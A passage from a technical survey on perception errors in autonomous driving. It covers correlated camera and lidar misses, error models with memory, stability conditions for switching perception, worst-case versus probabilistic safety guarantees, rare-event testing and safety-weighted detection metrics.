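Distant objects are hard for both detectors, which explains part of the difference in the last row. But even within each range of distances, the two detectors miss objects together more often than independence predicts, and the ratio of actual to predicted joint misses is highest close to the car. Small or partly hidden objects probably explain much of this. The miss rates are high partly because a detection counted as a miss if its position or size was too far off.

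Some causes affect both the camera and the lidar directly. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), strong light overexposed the camera and saturated the lidar at the same time, which made safety violations much more frequent. The fusion software worked well with a misaligned camera but poorly with a misaligned lidar. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also describes faults that arise after sensing, such as frozen or delayed frames. A calibration error can shift one sensor's data relative to another's even when each sensor appears to work normally.

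Taking the median of three distance readings, as in the braking example of Vin and colleagues, protects against one bad sensor but not against two that are wrong in the same direction.

### Models with memory

The simplest way to represent persistence is a Markov chain that switches the module between modes. The module may detect nearly everything in a good mode and almost nothing in a bad one. When the mode is not directly observable, the model is a hidden Markov model. The "detectable" property that Motro and Ghosh assign to each car is such a hidden mode.

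*PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) estimates switching probabilities from nuScenes, a set of drives recorded in Boston and Singapore. It divides the car's surroundings into sectors and rings, combines each zone with four levels of visibility, and counts how often an object goes from detected to missed and back. The probability of moving from state $k$ to state $l$ is the number of such moves divided by all moves out of $k$. Estimates for zones with few data also use data from neighbouring zones. The labels come twice per second, so the count can miss gaps much shorter than half a second. The model reproduces long gaps, but it draws a new position error for each detection, so it does not reproduce position errors that drift slowly.

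An autoregressive model handles slow drift by making each error depend on the one before:

$$e(t+1) = \varphi\, e(t) + n(t),$$

where $n(t)$ is fresh random noise and $\varphi$ sets the persistence. Take the scalar loop $x(t+1) = 0.5\,x(t) - 0.6\,e(t)$ and errors with standard deviation $\sigma$. The state then has a standard deviation of $0.69\,\sigma$ if the errors are independent ($\varphi = 0$) and $1.12\,\sigma$ if $\varphi = 0.9$. An error that stays constant throughout each run gives $1.2\,\sigma$, which matches the worst-case gain of this loop. Feedback averages out fast errors but follows slow ones.

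Piazzoni and colleagues also describe hybrid models, in which the error depends on both the mode and the previous error, and recurrent neural networks that learn the dependence from data.

### Stability with switching perception

Two papers from 2025 build such models into the design of a vehicle controller. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, combine random switching between modes, Gaussian noise and a bounded bias:

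$$y(k) = C_i\,x(k) + D_i\,w(k) + E_i\,v(k).$$

Here $x$ is the deviation from the desired motion, $w$ the noise and $v$ the bias. The matrices $C_i$, $D_i$ and $E_i$ depend on the current mode $i$, which lets the model represent a sensor that loses a measurement or becomes noisier. In each mode, the controller multiplies the estimate $y$ by a different gain.

Let $A_i$ be the matrix that maps one deviation to the next in mode $i$ when there is no noise or bias, and $p_{ij}$ the probability of switching from mode $i$ to mode $j$. The average squared deviation stays bounded if there are positive definite matrices $P_i$ such that

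$$\sum_j p_{ij}\, A_i^{\top} P_j A_i - P_i < 0 \quad \text{for every mode } i.$$

Each $P_i$ defines a weighted square of the deviation, $x^{\top}P_i x$. The condition requires this quantity to shrink on average from one step to the next, whichever mode the module is in. Noise and bias don't appear in the condition because they affect only the size of the remaining deviation.

Applied to the scalar loop, the condition shows what persistence does. An estimate halves the state, which multiplies its square by 0.25. Without an estimate, the state grows by 10 per cent and its square by 21 per cent. With independent misses at a rate of 10 per cent, the average factor is

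$$0.1 \cdot 1.21 + 0.9 \cdot 0.25 \approx 0.35,$$

so the loop is stable. With a repeat probability of 0.9, the missed mode alone contributes $0.9 \cdot 1.21 = 1.089$. This exceeds 1, and no choice of weights satisfies the condition. The average squared deviation then grows without limit, although the state is close to zero most of the time, because rare long gaps dominate the average. For a miss rate of 10 per cent, the limit is a repeat probability of about 0.825.

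Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, let the modes switch in continuous time and leave out the bias. With $q_{ij}$ as the switching rates per second and $A_i$ now the matrix that gives the rate of change of the deviation, the condition becomes

$$A_i^{\top}P_i + P_iA_i + \sum_j q_{ij}P_j < 0 \quad \text{for every mode } i.$$

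Both papers turn their conditions into optimisation problems that standard software can solve to find the controller's gains. They then simulate one car following another, with 200 runs in the first paper and 500 in the second. The shares and average gaps below follow from the published switching probabilities.

| Test | Time without a distance estimate | Average gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | 40% | 0.03 s | Both new controllers avoided collisions, a standard driving model did not |
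| Cruise control, fewer misses | 11% | 0.25 s | All four controllers were stable |
| Cruise control, more misses | 43% | 0.25 s | Only the new controller was stable |

The tests provide little evidence about long gaps. In the car-following test, the mode can switch every hundredth of a second, and the chance of a gap that lasts a whole second is around $2 \cdot 10^{-16}$. In the harder cruise-control test, gaps start more often but their average length is unchanged. Neither test varies persistence while holding the miss rate fixed, which would show the effect of persistence most clearly.

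The missed mode is also milder than its name suggests, because the controller loses the distance but still receives the relative speed. Yan and colleagues justify this by assuming that the car in front drives at constant speed, but in two of their three driving scenarios it speeds up and slows down. The gains also change with the mode, so the controller needs a signal that the car has been missed. A detector that misses a car gives the same output as it would for an empty road, so only a tracker that stores earlier detections could provide that signal.

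Even a valid condition gives a weaker guarantee than an invariant. If the average squared distance error is at most 1 square metre, Chebyshev's inequality limits the chance of being more than 5 metres off at a given moment to 4 per cent, but the chance of being that far off at some point during a drive can be much higher. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the switching rates must be known in advance, though they can change with weather, traffic and light.

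### The controller chooses the states

The overall error rate depends on which states the vehicle visits and on how often the module fails in each:

$$\text{error rate} = \sum_x d(x)\,q(x),$$

where $d(x)$ is the share of time spent in state $x$ and $q(x)$ the error rate there. A new controller changes $d$. A new environment, such as snow, changes $q$, and may change $d$ as well if the car then drives differently.

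Suppose a lane detector fails in 1 per cent of frames near the lane centre and in 20 per cent near the edges. A test car that steers using its exact position spends 98 per cent of its time near the centre, so the detector fails in 1.4 per cent of frames overall. When the car steers by the detector's estimates instead, it drifts more and spends only 80 per cent of its time near the centre. The overall error rate rises to 4.8 per cent, although the network, road and weather are the same.

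If the original data cover the states near the edge, engineers can correct this by weighting the error rate measured in each state by the share of time the car now spends there. If the test car never went near the edge, they need new images from those states. They also need new images when the environment changes, even from states the car has often visited.

Dean and colleagues warn that building a new controller from data collected under an old one always involves such a shift. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (2026) estimates its size for a neural network that replaces the controller used to collect the data. To a first approximation, a small error $\tilde\theta$ in the network's parameters moves the steady state by

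$$\Delta x \approx (I - \Phi)^{-1}\Lambda\,\tilde\theta,$$

where $\Lambda$ gives the immediate effect of the parameter error on the state, and $\Phi$ describes how much of a deviation remains after one step. In one dimension, a loop that halves deviations at every step doubles the immediate effect, while one that removes only 5 per cent per step multiplies it by 20.

Calibration can itself cause a distribution shift. Dixit and colleagues point out that once a robot starts using enlarged boxes around obstacles, it takes different routes from the robot that collected the calibration data. It then sees the obstacles from new angles, so the original guarantee no longer applies. Their worst-case calibration avoids this problem.

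The controller also affects how long errors persist. If low sun blinds a camera along 10 metres of road, a car travelling at 10 metres per second loses ten frames when the camera records ten frames per second. At half the speed, it loses twenty. A Markov chain fitted to the faster drives would underestimate the number of frames lost on the slower ones, even if glare affected the same positions.

### What each error model assumes

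Bounded errors and perception contracts allow any sequence of estimates within the allowed set, so correlation between errors over time can't invalidate the proof of correctness. Correlation does matter when assessing how well the perception system conforms to the contract. If 1 per cent of estimates violate it, scattered violations may do no harm, but the same number in a row could take the car off the road.

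A Markov chain built from a confusion matrix assumes that, given the true state, each report is independent of all earlier reports. Watson and colleagues relax this assumption by using a separate matrix for darkness and keeping it for 20 steps, but reports within each period are still independent given the true state.

Intervals around the error rates do not account for persistent errors. In the earlier interval example, a miss rate of 5 to 15 per cent limited the chance of three misses in a row to 0.34 per cent. The persistent detector's average miss rate of 10 per cent is in the middle of that interval, but the detector misses three frames in a row with probability $0.1 \cdot 0.9^2$, or 8.1 per cent. The interval would cover this detector only if it included the repeat probability of 0.9.

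A conformal bound for whole runs accounts for any correlation in the calibration runs without a model of it. Dixit and colleagues can also account for sensor errors that are correlated between nearby positions by treating them as fixed features of each room. Errors that change while the robot stands still are harder to account for, and Dixit and colleagues suggest adding time to the state.

The corresponding remedy for a confusion matrix is to add the previous report to the state. The taxiing model has 15 combinations of true position and heading and 15 possible reports, so the matrix would need 225 rows instead of 15. Boeing's 11,108 test images would average about 49 per row, and they would have to come from consecutive frames. The counts would also depend on how fast the plane was taxiing when the camera recorded the images.

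## Worst-case and probabilistic bounds compared

A safety proof built on a perception error model can establish that the system is always safe, that it is safe with a given probability, or that it is safe with a given probability at a stated confidence level. People call all three results safety guarantees, but they allow very different accident rates.

### Three guarantees and their quantifiers

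A worst-case guarantee covers every starting state in a set $X_0$ and every sequence of errors from a set $E$:

$$\forall x(0)\in X_0,\ \ \forall e(0),\dots,e(T)\in E,\ \ \forall t\le T:\quad x(t)\ \text{is safe}.$$

It promises nothing about a run in which even one error lies outside $E$.

A per-run guarantee allows a share of the runs to fail. The starting state, the conditions and the errors are random, and

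$$\Pr_{\text{run}}\big[\,\forall t\le T:\ x(t)\ \text{is safe}\,\big]\ \ge\ 1-\alpha.$$

A guarantee with confidence also allows for misleading test data:

$$\Pr_{\text{data}}\Big[\,\Pr_{\text{run}}\big[\,\forall t\le T:\ x(t)\ \text{is safe}\,\big]\ge p\,\Big]\ \ge\ c.$$

Peper and colleagues' guarantee for the original environment contains two nested probabilities. The inner one is taken over runs, and the outer one is taken over possible sets of test data.

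Suppose a manufacturer advertises a delivery robot as "proved safe at 95 per cent", and each robot makes 1,000 trips a year. If this is a per-run guarantee, 50 of those trips may end in a collision. If it means 95 per cent confidence that at least 99.9 per cent of trips are safe, a buyer should expect at most one collision a year, unless the test data were misleading, in which case every robot of this design is less safe than promised. The 95 per cent could also come from a worst-case proof for perception errors up to 20 centimetres, together with tests in which the errors stayed that small on 95 per cent of trips. In that case, 50 collisions a year are again possible.

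Multiplying the confidence $c$ by the probability $p$ gives a per-run guarantee, here $0.95 \cdot 0.999$, or 94.9 per cent. The reverse conversion loses much more, because a 95 per cent average over possible data sets still allows a 10 per cent chance that half of all trips fail.

Even careful papers leave out quantifiers in their theorems. Cleaveland and colleagues' main theorem gives an interval for the probability of safety but omits the confidence level, which appears only in the preceding argument. Geng and colleagues state their theorem as a probability over new runs, although the conformal prediction guarantee also averages over calibration sets.

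### Worst-case bounds

A worst-case bound needs no probability distribution. It covers rare errors as well as common ones and allows any correlation between them. It also combines easily with other bounds. For example, if a proof assumes a position error below 20 centimetres and a braking delay below 0.1 seconds, it holds as long as both assumptions do, however many trips the car makes.

The main objection to a worst-case bound is that a single outlier can make it useless. Suppose a perception module errs by less than 20 centimetres in 99,999 frames and by 3 metres in one. With a limit of 3 metres, no lane-keeping controller could be proved safe. With a limit of 20 centimetres, the proof does not cover the run with the outlier, even if the car stayed in its lane. A proof that tolerates a few bad estimates in a row reduces this problem but requires justifying the limit on how many.

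A worst-case bound on perception error usually comes from data. If engineers set it to the largest error in 1,000 recorded runs, the error in the next run under the same conditions exceeds it with a probability of up to 1 in 1,001. This makes the bound probabilistic, and calling it "worst-case" leaves out the probability.

Geng and colleagues criticise an earlier analysis of vision-based controllers for choosing the bound by hand, which they argue makes a formal guarantee impossible. Their conclusion is slightly too strong, because a hand-chosen bound can still serve as a requirement for the perception module.

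### Probabilistic bounds

A probabilistic bound can tolerate outliers if they are rare enough. Regulators can also compare its result with an accident rate to help them decide whether a system is safe enough.

The first difficulty is that a probabilistic bound applies to one distribution of runs, and the failures it permits may all occur in the same kind of run. In the mountain-car experiment of Geng and colleagues, they could all come from starts near one end of the range of starting positions. An operator who always started the car there would then see failures in far more than the permitted 5 per cent of runs, whereas a worst-case proof would cover each starting position separately.

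Failure probabilities also add up when a proof relies on several bounds. If the bound on perception error fails in 5 per cent of runs, and bounds on wind and tyre grip fail in 1 per cent each, a proof that needs all three is guaranteed to hold in only 93 per cent of runs. The sum is valid however the failures are correlated, but it is often pessimistic. The chance of a failure also grows over repeated runs. If a guarantee holds with 95 per cent probability in each of 14 independent runs, the chance that it fails at least once can be 51 per cent. Watson and colleagues' bound for sequences of scenarios similarly weakens as the sequence gets longer.

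Finally, small failure probabilities require enormous amounts of data.

### What survives a hybrid proof

Many recent proofs combine the two approaches, as Geng and colleagues do when they feed conformal error limits into a worst-case reachability analysis.

The worst-case step does not reduce the guaranteed probability, so the system is safe with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The actual probability may be higher, since a run may stay safe after an error exceeds its limit.

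Cleaveland and colleagues apply the worst case to detection rates instead of errors. The resulting probability of safety, $p$, holds with the same confidence as the claim that all their intervals are correct.

In both methods, the statistical step limits the final guarantee. A more precise reachability analysis can prove a larger distance from the wall, but it can't turn a 95 per cent error bound into a 99.9999 per cent one.

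### The arithmetic of rare events

A perception module that violates its contract in one frame out of 100,000 may seem reliable. At ten frames per second, however, it processes 36,000 frames an hour. The union bound on the chance of at least one violation in an hour is

$$36{,}000 \cdot 10^{-5} = 0.36.$$

If the violations are independent, the exact chance is 0.30. If they always come in groups of ten, it is about 0.035. The union bound holds in both cases. A bound of $10^{-7}$ per hour would require the module to violate its contract in at most one frame in 360 billion.

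Testing for rare failures takes correspondingly long. The calculation for an error that never occurred in testing also works in reverse. Solving $(1-\mu)^n \le 0.05$ for $n$ gives the number of failure-free independent runs needed for 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below $\mu$:

$$n \ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\mu)} \ \approx\ \frac{3}{\mu}.$$

To show that a failure rate is at most one in a million, engineers need about three million runs without a failure. If they plan to accept one failure, they need 4.7 million.

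Conformal prediction needs 999,999 runs for the same failure rate, but achieves it only on average over calibration sets. A particular set has a 37 per cent chance of giving a bound with a higher failure rate. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent requires the three million runs.

A test plan should also be likely to pass a good system. Suppose the limit is one failure in 1,000 and the true rate is half that. The system has only a 22 per cent chance of completing the 3,000 tests without a failure. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) calculates that running 19,439 tests and allowing some failures raises this chance to 80 per cent at the same confidence level.

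### Target rates

Regulators' targets are far lower than the failure rates in most perception research. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) gives an indicative target of $10^{-7}$ fatalities per hour of operation for driverless vehicles in the EU. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leads to no unreasonable risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the 2022 regulation but left this figure unchanged.

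For large aircraft, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets targets for each failure condition, such as the loss of a particular function. The last column shows how long a single vehicle would have to operate without such an event to demonstrate the rate at 95 per cent confidence.

| Event | Target per hour | Operation without the event |
|---|---|---|
| Fatality involving a driverless vehicle (EU, indicative) | $10^{-7}$ | 3,400 years |
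| Hazardous failure condition in an aircraft (FAA) | $10^{-7}$ | 3,400 years |
| Catastrophic failure condition in an aircraft (FAA) | $10^{-9}$ | 340,000 years |

The aircraft figure comes from an error budget. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the aim was for all aircraft systems together to cause less than one accident per 10 million hours. Dividing this rate among an assumed 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident gives $10^{-9}$ per hour for each.

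Research papers typically aim to keep errors within their limits in 95 per cent of runs. Geng and colleagues used runs of 90 steps, which would take nine seconds at ten steps per second. A car that drove such runs back to back would complete 400 an hour and could exceed its error limits in 20 of them. It would meet the EU figure only if at most one in 200 million of these violations led to a death. Geng and colleagues are demonstrating a method and do not propose to certify a car at 95 per cent. Even so, collecting more of the same data would not close a gap of this size.

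*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) estimates the cost of direct evidence. It starts from at least 250 million kilometres of driving per fatality in Germany and assumes that one image every 10 metres is enough, which makes 25 billion images. It multiplies this by 3 for statistical confidence, by 10 because people will expect machines to be safer than human drivers, and by 2 because perception may cause only half of the accidents. Labelling the resulting 1.5 trillion images would cost 1.16 trillion euros, about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. The safety factors are guesses, but this is the paper's most favourable case.

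Fixing faults during testing doesn't help much either. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines models that predict a program's failure rate from the faults already found and removed. For one program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour flight, and that finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

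### Whether redundant sensors can close the gap

Redundancy can reduce the testing needed to support a probabilistic bound. If two sensing channels each fail with probability $10^{-4}$ in an hour, and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour with probability $10^{-8}$. Engineers could then test each channel for about 37,000 failure-free hours instead of testing the whole system for 300 million. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) uses this argument for a target of $10^{-9}$ accidents per hour and reduces the requirement from over a billion hours of data to about 100,000 examples.

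Each channel must be able to keep the car safe on its own. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) contrasts this design with the usual one, which merges camera, radar and lidar into a single picture of the surroundings. The merged sensors overlap, but they don't form independent channels.

How often two channels fail together also depends on how long each failure lasts. If each channel fails $\lambda$ times an hour and stays faulty for $d$ hours, their failures overlap about $2d\lambda^2$ times an hour. With $\lambda = 10^{-4}$, failures that last one second overlap about once in 180 billion hours. Failures that last ten hours, such as those caused by mud left on a sensor, overlap about once in 5 million hours.

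Even a weak correlation can cancel the benefit. For two channels with failure probability $q$ and correlation $\rho$,

$$P(\text{both fail}) = q^2 + \rho\,q\,(1-q).$$

Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of networks to classify small images, and the errors of even the most different pairs had a correlation of nearly 0.6. If each network fails with probability $q = 10^{-4}$, the chance of a joint failure is then $6\cdot 10^{-5}$, so the second network prevents only 40 per cent of failures. To keep the joint rate within twice the $10^{-8}$ expected from independent failures, the correlation could be no higher than about 0.0001. Special training reduced the average correlation to zero but made the individual networks less accurate. Giving the networks different views of an object reduced the correlation more efficiently, though not enough to achieve the full reduction in test data. The tasks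 were simple and errors were frequent, so the correlation of 0.6 may not apply to rare failures in a car.

The 2017 paper relaxes the independence assumption, allowing joint errors to be up to $c$ times as frequent as full independence would predict, where $c$ is a modest constant. It argues that different sensors fail for different reasons, such as metal objects for radar and bad weather for cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but a camera tends to miss objects while lidar may report ones that aren't there.

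This argument is plausible for many errors, but it gives little indication of how large $c$ is for rare ones. In counts by Cao and colleagues from real drives, camera and lidar missed objects together about 1.5 times as often as they would if their misses were independent. This low ratio offers little reassurance, because with miss rates of 54 and 40 per cent it could not have exceeded 1.9. For two channels that each fail once in 100,000 hours, the ratio could be as high as 100,000.

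Butler and Finelli show why testing would not reveal that failures are dependent. Suppose three versions of a program vote on each output, and each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, two will fail together about once in 3 billion hours. If a common cause makes two fail together once in 10 million hours, the rate is over 300 times higher, but a test lasting 100 years would most likely still show no joint failure. Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. Joint failures were far more frequent than they would have been if the versions had failed independently.

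Redundancy can make a car much safer, especially when the sensors work on different physical principles. But multiplying the sensors' failure probabilities requires evidence that they rarely fail together, and at the target failure rates, getting that evidence takes about as much testing as the complete system would.

Under the FAA's guidance, multiple failures count as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, and no single failure may be catastrophic. The guidance lists a sensor that supplies several systems as a possible common cause of failure, so two networks that read the same camera would not count as two independent safeguards.

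## Measuring the perception errors that matter for safety

Developers usually choose an object detector by its score on a standard data set, long before anyone estimates how often the finished car will crash. These scores treat most errors alike, regardless of how they affect the car's driving. Since 2020, researchers have proposed scores that give more weight to errors that could cause an accident.

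### Standard detection scores

To score a detector, a program compares its reports with labels drawn by people. A report counts as correct if it matches a labelled object closely enough. One common test divides the area shared by the reported and labelled boxes by the total area they cover, and requires a result of at least 70 per cent. Another requires the centres of the two boxes to be within a set distance of each other, such as 1 metre.

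Let $TP$ be the number of correct reports, $FP$ the number of reports that match no object, and $FN$ the number of missed objects. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}.$$

Detectors attach a confidence score to each report, and developers set the threshold a score must reach for the report to count. Lowering this threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall for all thresholds. Mean average precision (mAP) averages this area over classes such as cars and pedestrians. The mean position error is the average distance between the reported and true positions of matched objects, so a missed pedestrian does not affect it.

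The nuScenes detection score (NDS), named after the driving data set, combines these measures:

$$\text{NDS} = \frac12\left[\text{mAP} + \frac15\sum_{i=1}^{5}\big(1-\min(1,e_i)\big)\right],$$

where the $e_i$ are the average errors in position, size, heading, speed and other attributes.

### Two detectors with equal recall

Suppose a test drive contains 1,000 labelled objects, counting each object once per frame. Detectors A and B both find 990 of them and report nothing that isn't there, so both have 99 per cent recall and 100 per cent precision. Detector A misses ten parked cars, all beside the road and more than 70 metres away. Detector B misses a pedestrian in the car's path for ten successive frames, or one second.

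The car is travelling at 10 metres per second and can brake at 6 metres per second squared, so it needs 8.3 metres to stop. The pedestrian is 15 metres ahead when the misses begin. With detector A, the car brakes at once and stops 6.7 metres short of the pedestrian. With detector B, it starts braking 5 metres from the pedestrian and hits them at 6.3 metres per second.

If A missed ten more parked cars, its recall would fall to 98 per cent and B would have the better score. B could also have the smaller mean position error. Averaging over classes may lower B's score more, because pedestrians are often rarer than cars and each missed pedestrian then has a larger effect. But missing ten pedestrians on a distant pavement would lower the score just as much.

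### Scores based on the car's plan

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, score detections by how much they change the car's plan. They trained a neural network on recorded traffic to predict where a vehicle will drive over the next four seconds, given a map and the objects around it. The network outputs a probability for each cell of a grid. It runs once with the true objects $o^*$ and once with the detected objects $o$, and the score adds up the differences over the future time steps $\Delta$:

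$$\text{PKL} = \sum_{\Delta} D_{KL}\big(p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o^*)\,\big\|\,p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o)\big).$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}(P\|Q) = \sum P\ln(P/Q)$, is zero when the two distributions are identical.

In a simplified example, the plan is either "brake" or "go on". With the true objects, the planner brakes with probability 0.9. If missing the pedestrian lowers this to 0.1, the divergence is 1.76. If missing a parked car lowers it only to 0.88, the divergence is 0.002.

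In tests on nuScenes by Philion and colleagues, PKL penalised misses more heavily when the missed vehicles were close or fast, while NDS hardly changed. The researchers then showed people pairs of flawed detections that PKL and NDS ranked in opposite orders. In 79 per cent of 730 responses, covering 75 scenes, people's judgement of which errors were more dangerous matched PKL's ranking. This is evidence that PKL matches intuition, but the survey did not test whether it predicts crashes.

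PKL also measures how much the plan changes, not how dangerous the change is. If a falsely detected obstacle raises the probability of braking from 0.1 to 0.9, the divergence is again 1.76, so braking unnecessarily scores as badly as driving at a pedestrian.

Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, avoid running a planner. They learn a cost function $c$ from human driving, with penalties for leaving the lane, abrupt control and coming close to others. Its gradient with respect to another road user's position shows how strongly a small shift in that position affects the cost. They use the gradient to weight an ordinary error measure:

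$$\text{weighted error} = \frac1N\sum_{a=1}^{N} f\big(|\nabla_a c|\big)\cdot \text{error}_a.$$

In a simulated head-on encounter, they compared two forecasts of another vehicle's path with equal position errors. The forecast that veered into the car's path had a gradient of 0.90, the one that veered away had 0.21, and the true path had 0.57. The weight is 1 plus any excess over the true path's gradient, so the first forecast's error counts 33 per cent more. (The paper gives 25 per cent, which is how much less the second forecast's error counts.)

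For detections, Ivanovic and Pavone use the gradient differently, requiring a more accurate position for objects that strongly affect the plan. This does not distinguish detectors A and B, because an object with no matching report counts as one miss regardless of the accuracy required.

### Zones where an error could cause a collision

*Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation* (Topan, Leung and colleagues, 2022) computes a zone around the car and counts only errors inside it. The zone contains every combination of relative position, heading and speeds from which the car and another vehicle could collide before the car has stopped. The calculation works backwards from collisions and assumes both vehicles may steer towards each other.

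They call a zone complete if it contains every object that matters for safety, and sound if it contains no others. Completeness is essential, while an unsound zone only makes the requirements on the detector stricter than necessary. Their zone is complete only if the vehicles meet certain assumptions, such as a reaction time of at most half a second and a top speed of 20 metres per second.

The worked example concerns false detections of vehicles, which could make the car brake so hard that another vehicle hits it from behind. A false detection is inside the zone that matters for safety if the car could collide with the detected vehicle despite braking at 3.5 metres per second squared after the reaction time. Of 4,644 false detections on the nuScenes dataset, only 35 were inside this zone. A circle based on the car's stopping distance contained 305, but left out 13 of the 35 because it ignored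 the other vehicle's motion.

Topan and colleagues leave missed objects to future work. With suitable assumptions, such a zone would include B's pedestrian and exclude A's parked cars. In a follow-up, Topan, Chen and colleagues computed separate zones for different manoeuvres. These zones were up to 76 per cent smaller and still complete.

More recent scores also consider how serious an error is. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds up the braking caused by detecting objects that aren't there and records the peak braking needed to avoid missed objects. In the pedestrian example, stopping in time requires braking at 3.3 metres per second squared from 15 metres away but 8.3 from 6 metres, which is harder than the car can brake. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) changes average precision to focus on visible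 objects that affect the plan and on the clearance needed to avoid them. *EPSM* (2025) combines object and lane errors in a single safety score, but states that this offline score cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety.

### Counting the facts a planner needs

A car that must stop for a group of pedestrians does not need to detect all of them. *Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection for Autonomous Systems* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2022) therefore replaces the object classes in a confusion matrix with propositions such as "there is a pedestrian". It also uses a separate matrix for each distance range.

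The final version of the work, *IROS2023 Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection* (2023), tested the YOLOv3 detector on 85 nuScenes scenes. Within 10 metres, the detector found 31 of 152 pedestrians (20 per cent). It reported at least one pedestrian in 27 of the 101 frames that contained any (27 per cent).

Badithela and colleagues used these matrices to build Markov chains for their earlier example of a car approaching a pedestrian. The car had only about a 20 per cent probability of meeting its requirements, partly because the detector had been trained on different data. At low speeds, sorting the matrix by distance doubled the calculated probability. With randomly generated matrices, the probability was close to 100 per cent once the detector recognised more than 99 per cent of pedestrians.

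A proposition that is too broad can hide a dangerous miss. If a detector finds someone on the pavement but misses another person in the road, it still correctly evaluates "there is a pedestrian within 10 metres" as true. The proposition would have to specify the car's path to rule this out.

### Training on the errors that matter

The same idea can guide training. In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022), a risk function $\rho(s,\epsilon)$ estimates the future cost of making error $\epsilon$ in state $s$. It can average over all outcomes or only over the worst ones. The training loss adds this risk to the ordinary loss $L$:

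$$L_R = L(s,\hat s) + \lambda\,\rho(s,\hat s - s),$$

where $\hat s$ is the estimate and $\lambda$ sets the importance of risk. Corso and colleagues also collect more training data from states with a high value of

$$w(s) = \max_{\epsilon}\rho(s,\epsilon) - \rho(s,0),$$

where an error makes the greatest difference. A state in which a crash is inevitable gets a low weight, since even perfect perception would not help.

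In one test, a controller used a camera to balance a pendulum. If the pendulum is leaning, overestimating the angle makes the controller push harder towards upright, while underestimating it by the same amount may make the controller do nothing. Ordinary squared error penalizes both mistakes equally. Adding risk to the loss kept the pendulum up for an average of 492 steps instead of 234, in runs limited to 500.

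Corso and colleagues simulated 1,000 encounters for a collision-avoidance system that detects other aircraft by camera. All of the encounters would end in a near-collision without evasive action. Collecting training data according to risk reduced near-collisions by 33 per cent compared with ordinary training, and the reduction rose to 37 per cent when risk was also added to the loss. This comparison does not penalise false alarms, and Corso and colleagues stress that their method does not guarantee safety.

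### How well scores predict driving

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) provide the most direct evidence in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*. They trained eight types of lidar detector and saved each one halfway through training and at the end, which gave 16 detectors. They tested each detector with the same planner on 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in CARLA. The table shows the absolute value of each score's correlation with the number of collisions and with CARLA's driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

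| Score | Driving score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Average precision weighted by heading accuracy | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Change in the plan's final point | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Weighting average precision towards nearby objects raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955 but lowered its correlation with the driving score. Ordinary scores did well, and the planner-based scores did worse even though they used the same planner as the car. Schreier and colleagues did not test PKL itself.

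In practice, detectors that miss fewer objects overall often miss fewer important ones too. The ranking of the scores is much less certain. If the 16 detectors were independent, the 95 per cent interval for the correlation of 0.85 would run from 0.62 to 0.95, which includes every other value in that column. The real interval is probably wider, because the detectors came in pairs of the same type.

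The offline scores also came from recordings of the same drives that produced the collisions. A developer who tests on a fixed data set doesn't have such matched recordings, and a different detector can lead the car into different states. Correlations across good and poor detectors are also little help in choosing between two good ones that differ only in rare, dangerous misses.

Newer studies of complete driving programs show that scores on recorded data can be a poor guide to how well the programs drive. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight programs' scores for paths planned on recorded data with their closed-loop driving. A combined score for safety and progress had a correlation of 0.90 with driving quality, and progress alone had 0.83, but a collision score had only 0.45. With eight programs, a correlation below about 0.7 could easily be due to chance.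 *iPad* (2025) tested 20 saved versions of a driving program and found a negative correlation between collision scores and closed-loop performance. The paper suggests this is because vehicles in the recordings cannot react to the car.

These two studies scored plans rather than detections. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) scores detections using simple constraints on the reported boxes, and checks that score against collision rates in closed-loop simulation. Such checks remain uncommon. The effort-based metrics, for example, have not yet been validated in a closed loop.

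### Dependence on one planner

Ivanovic and Pavone object that when a planner-based score drops, developers can't tell whether the detector or the planner caused the drop. A better planner might tolerate the same errors. Their cost function doesn't rely on a particular planner, but it still depends on one set of human driving data and one choice of penalties.

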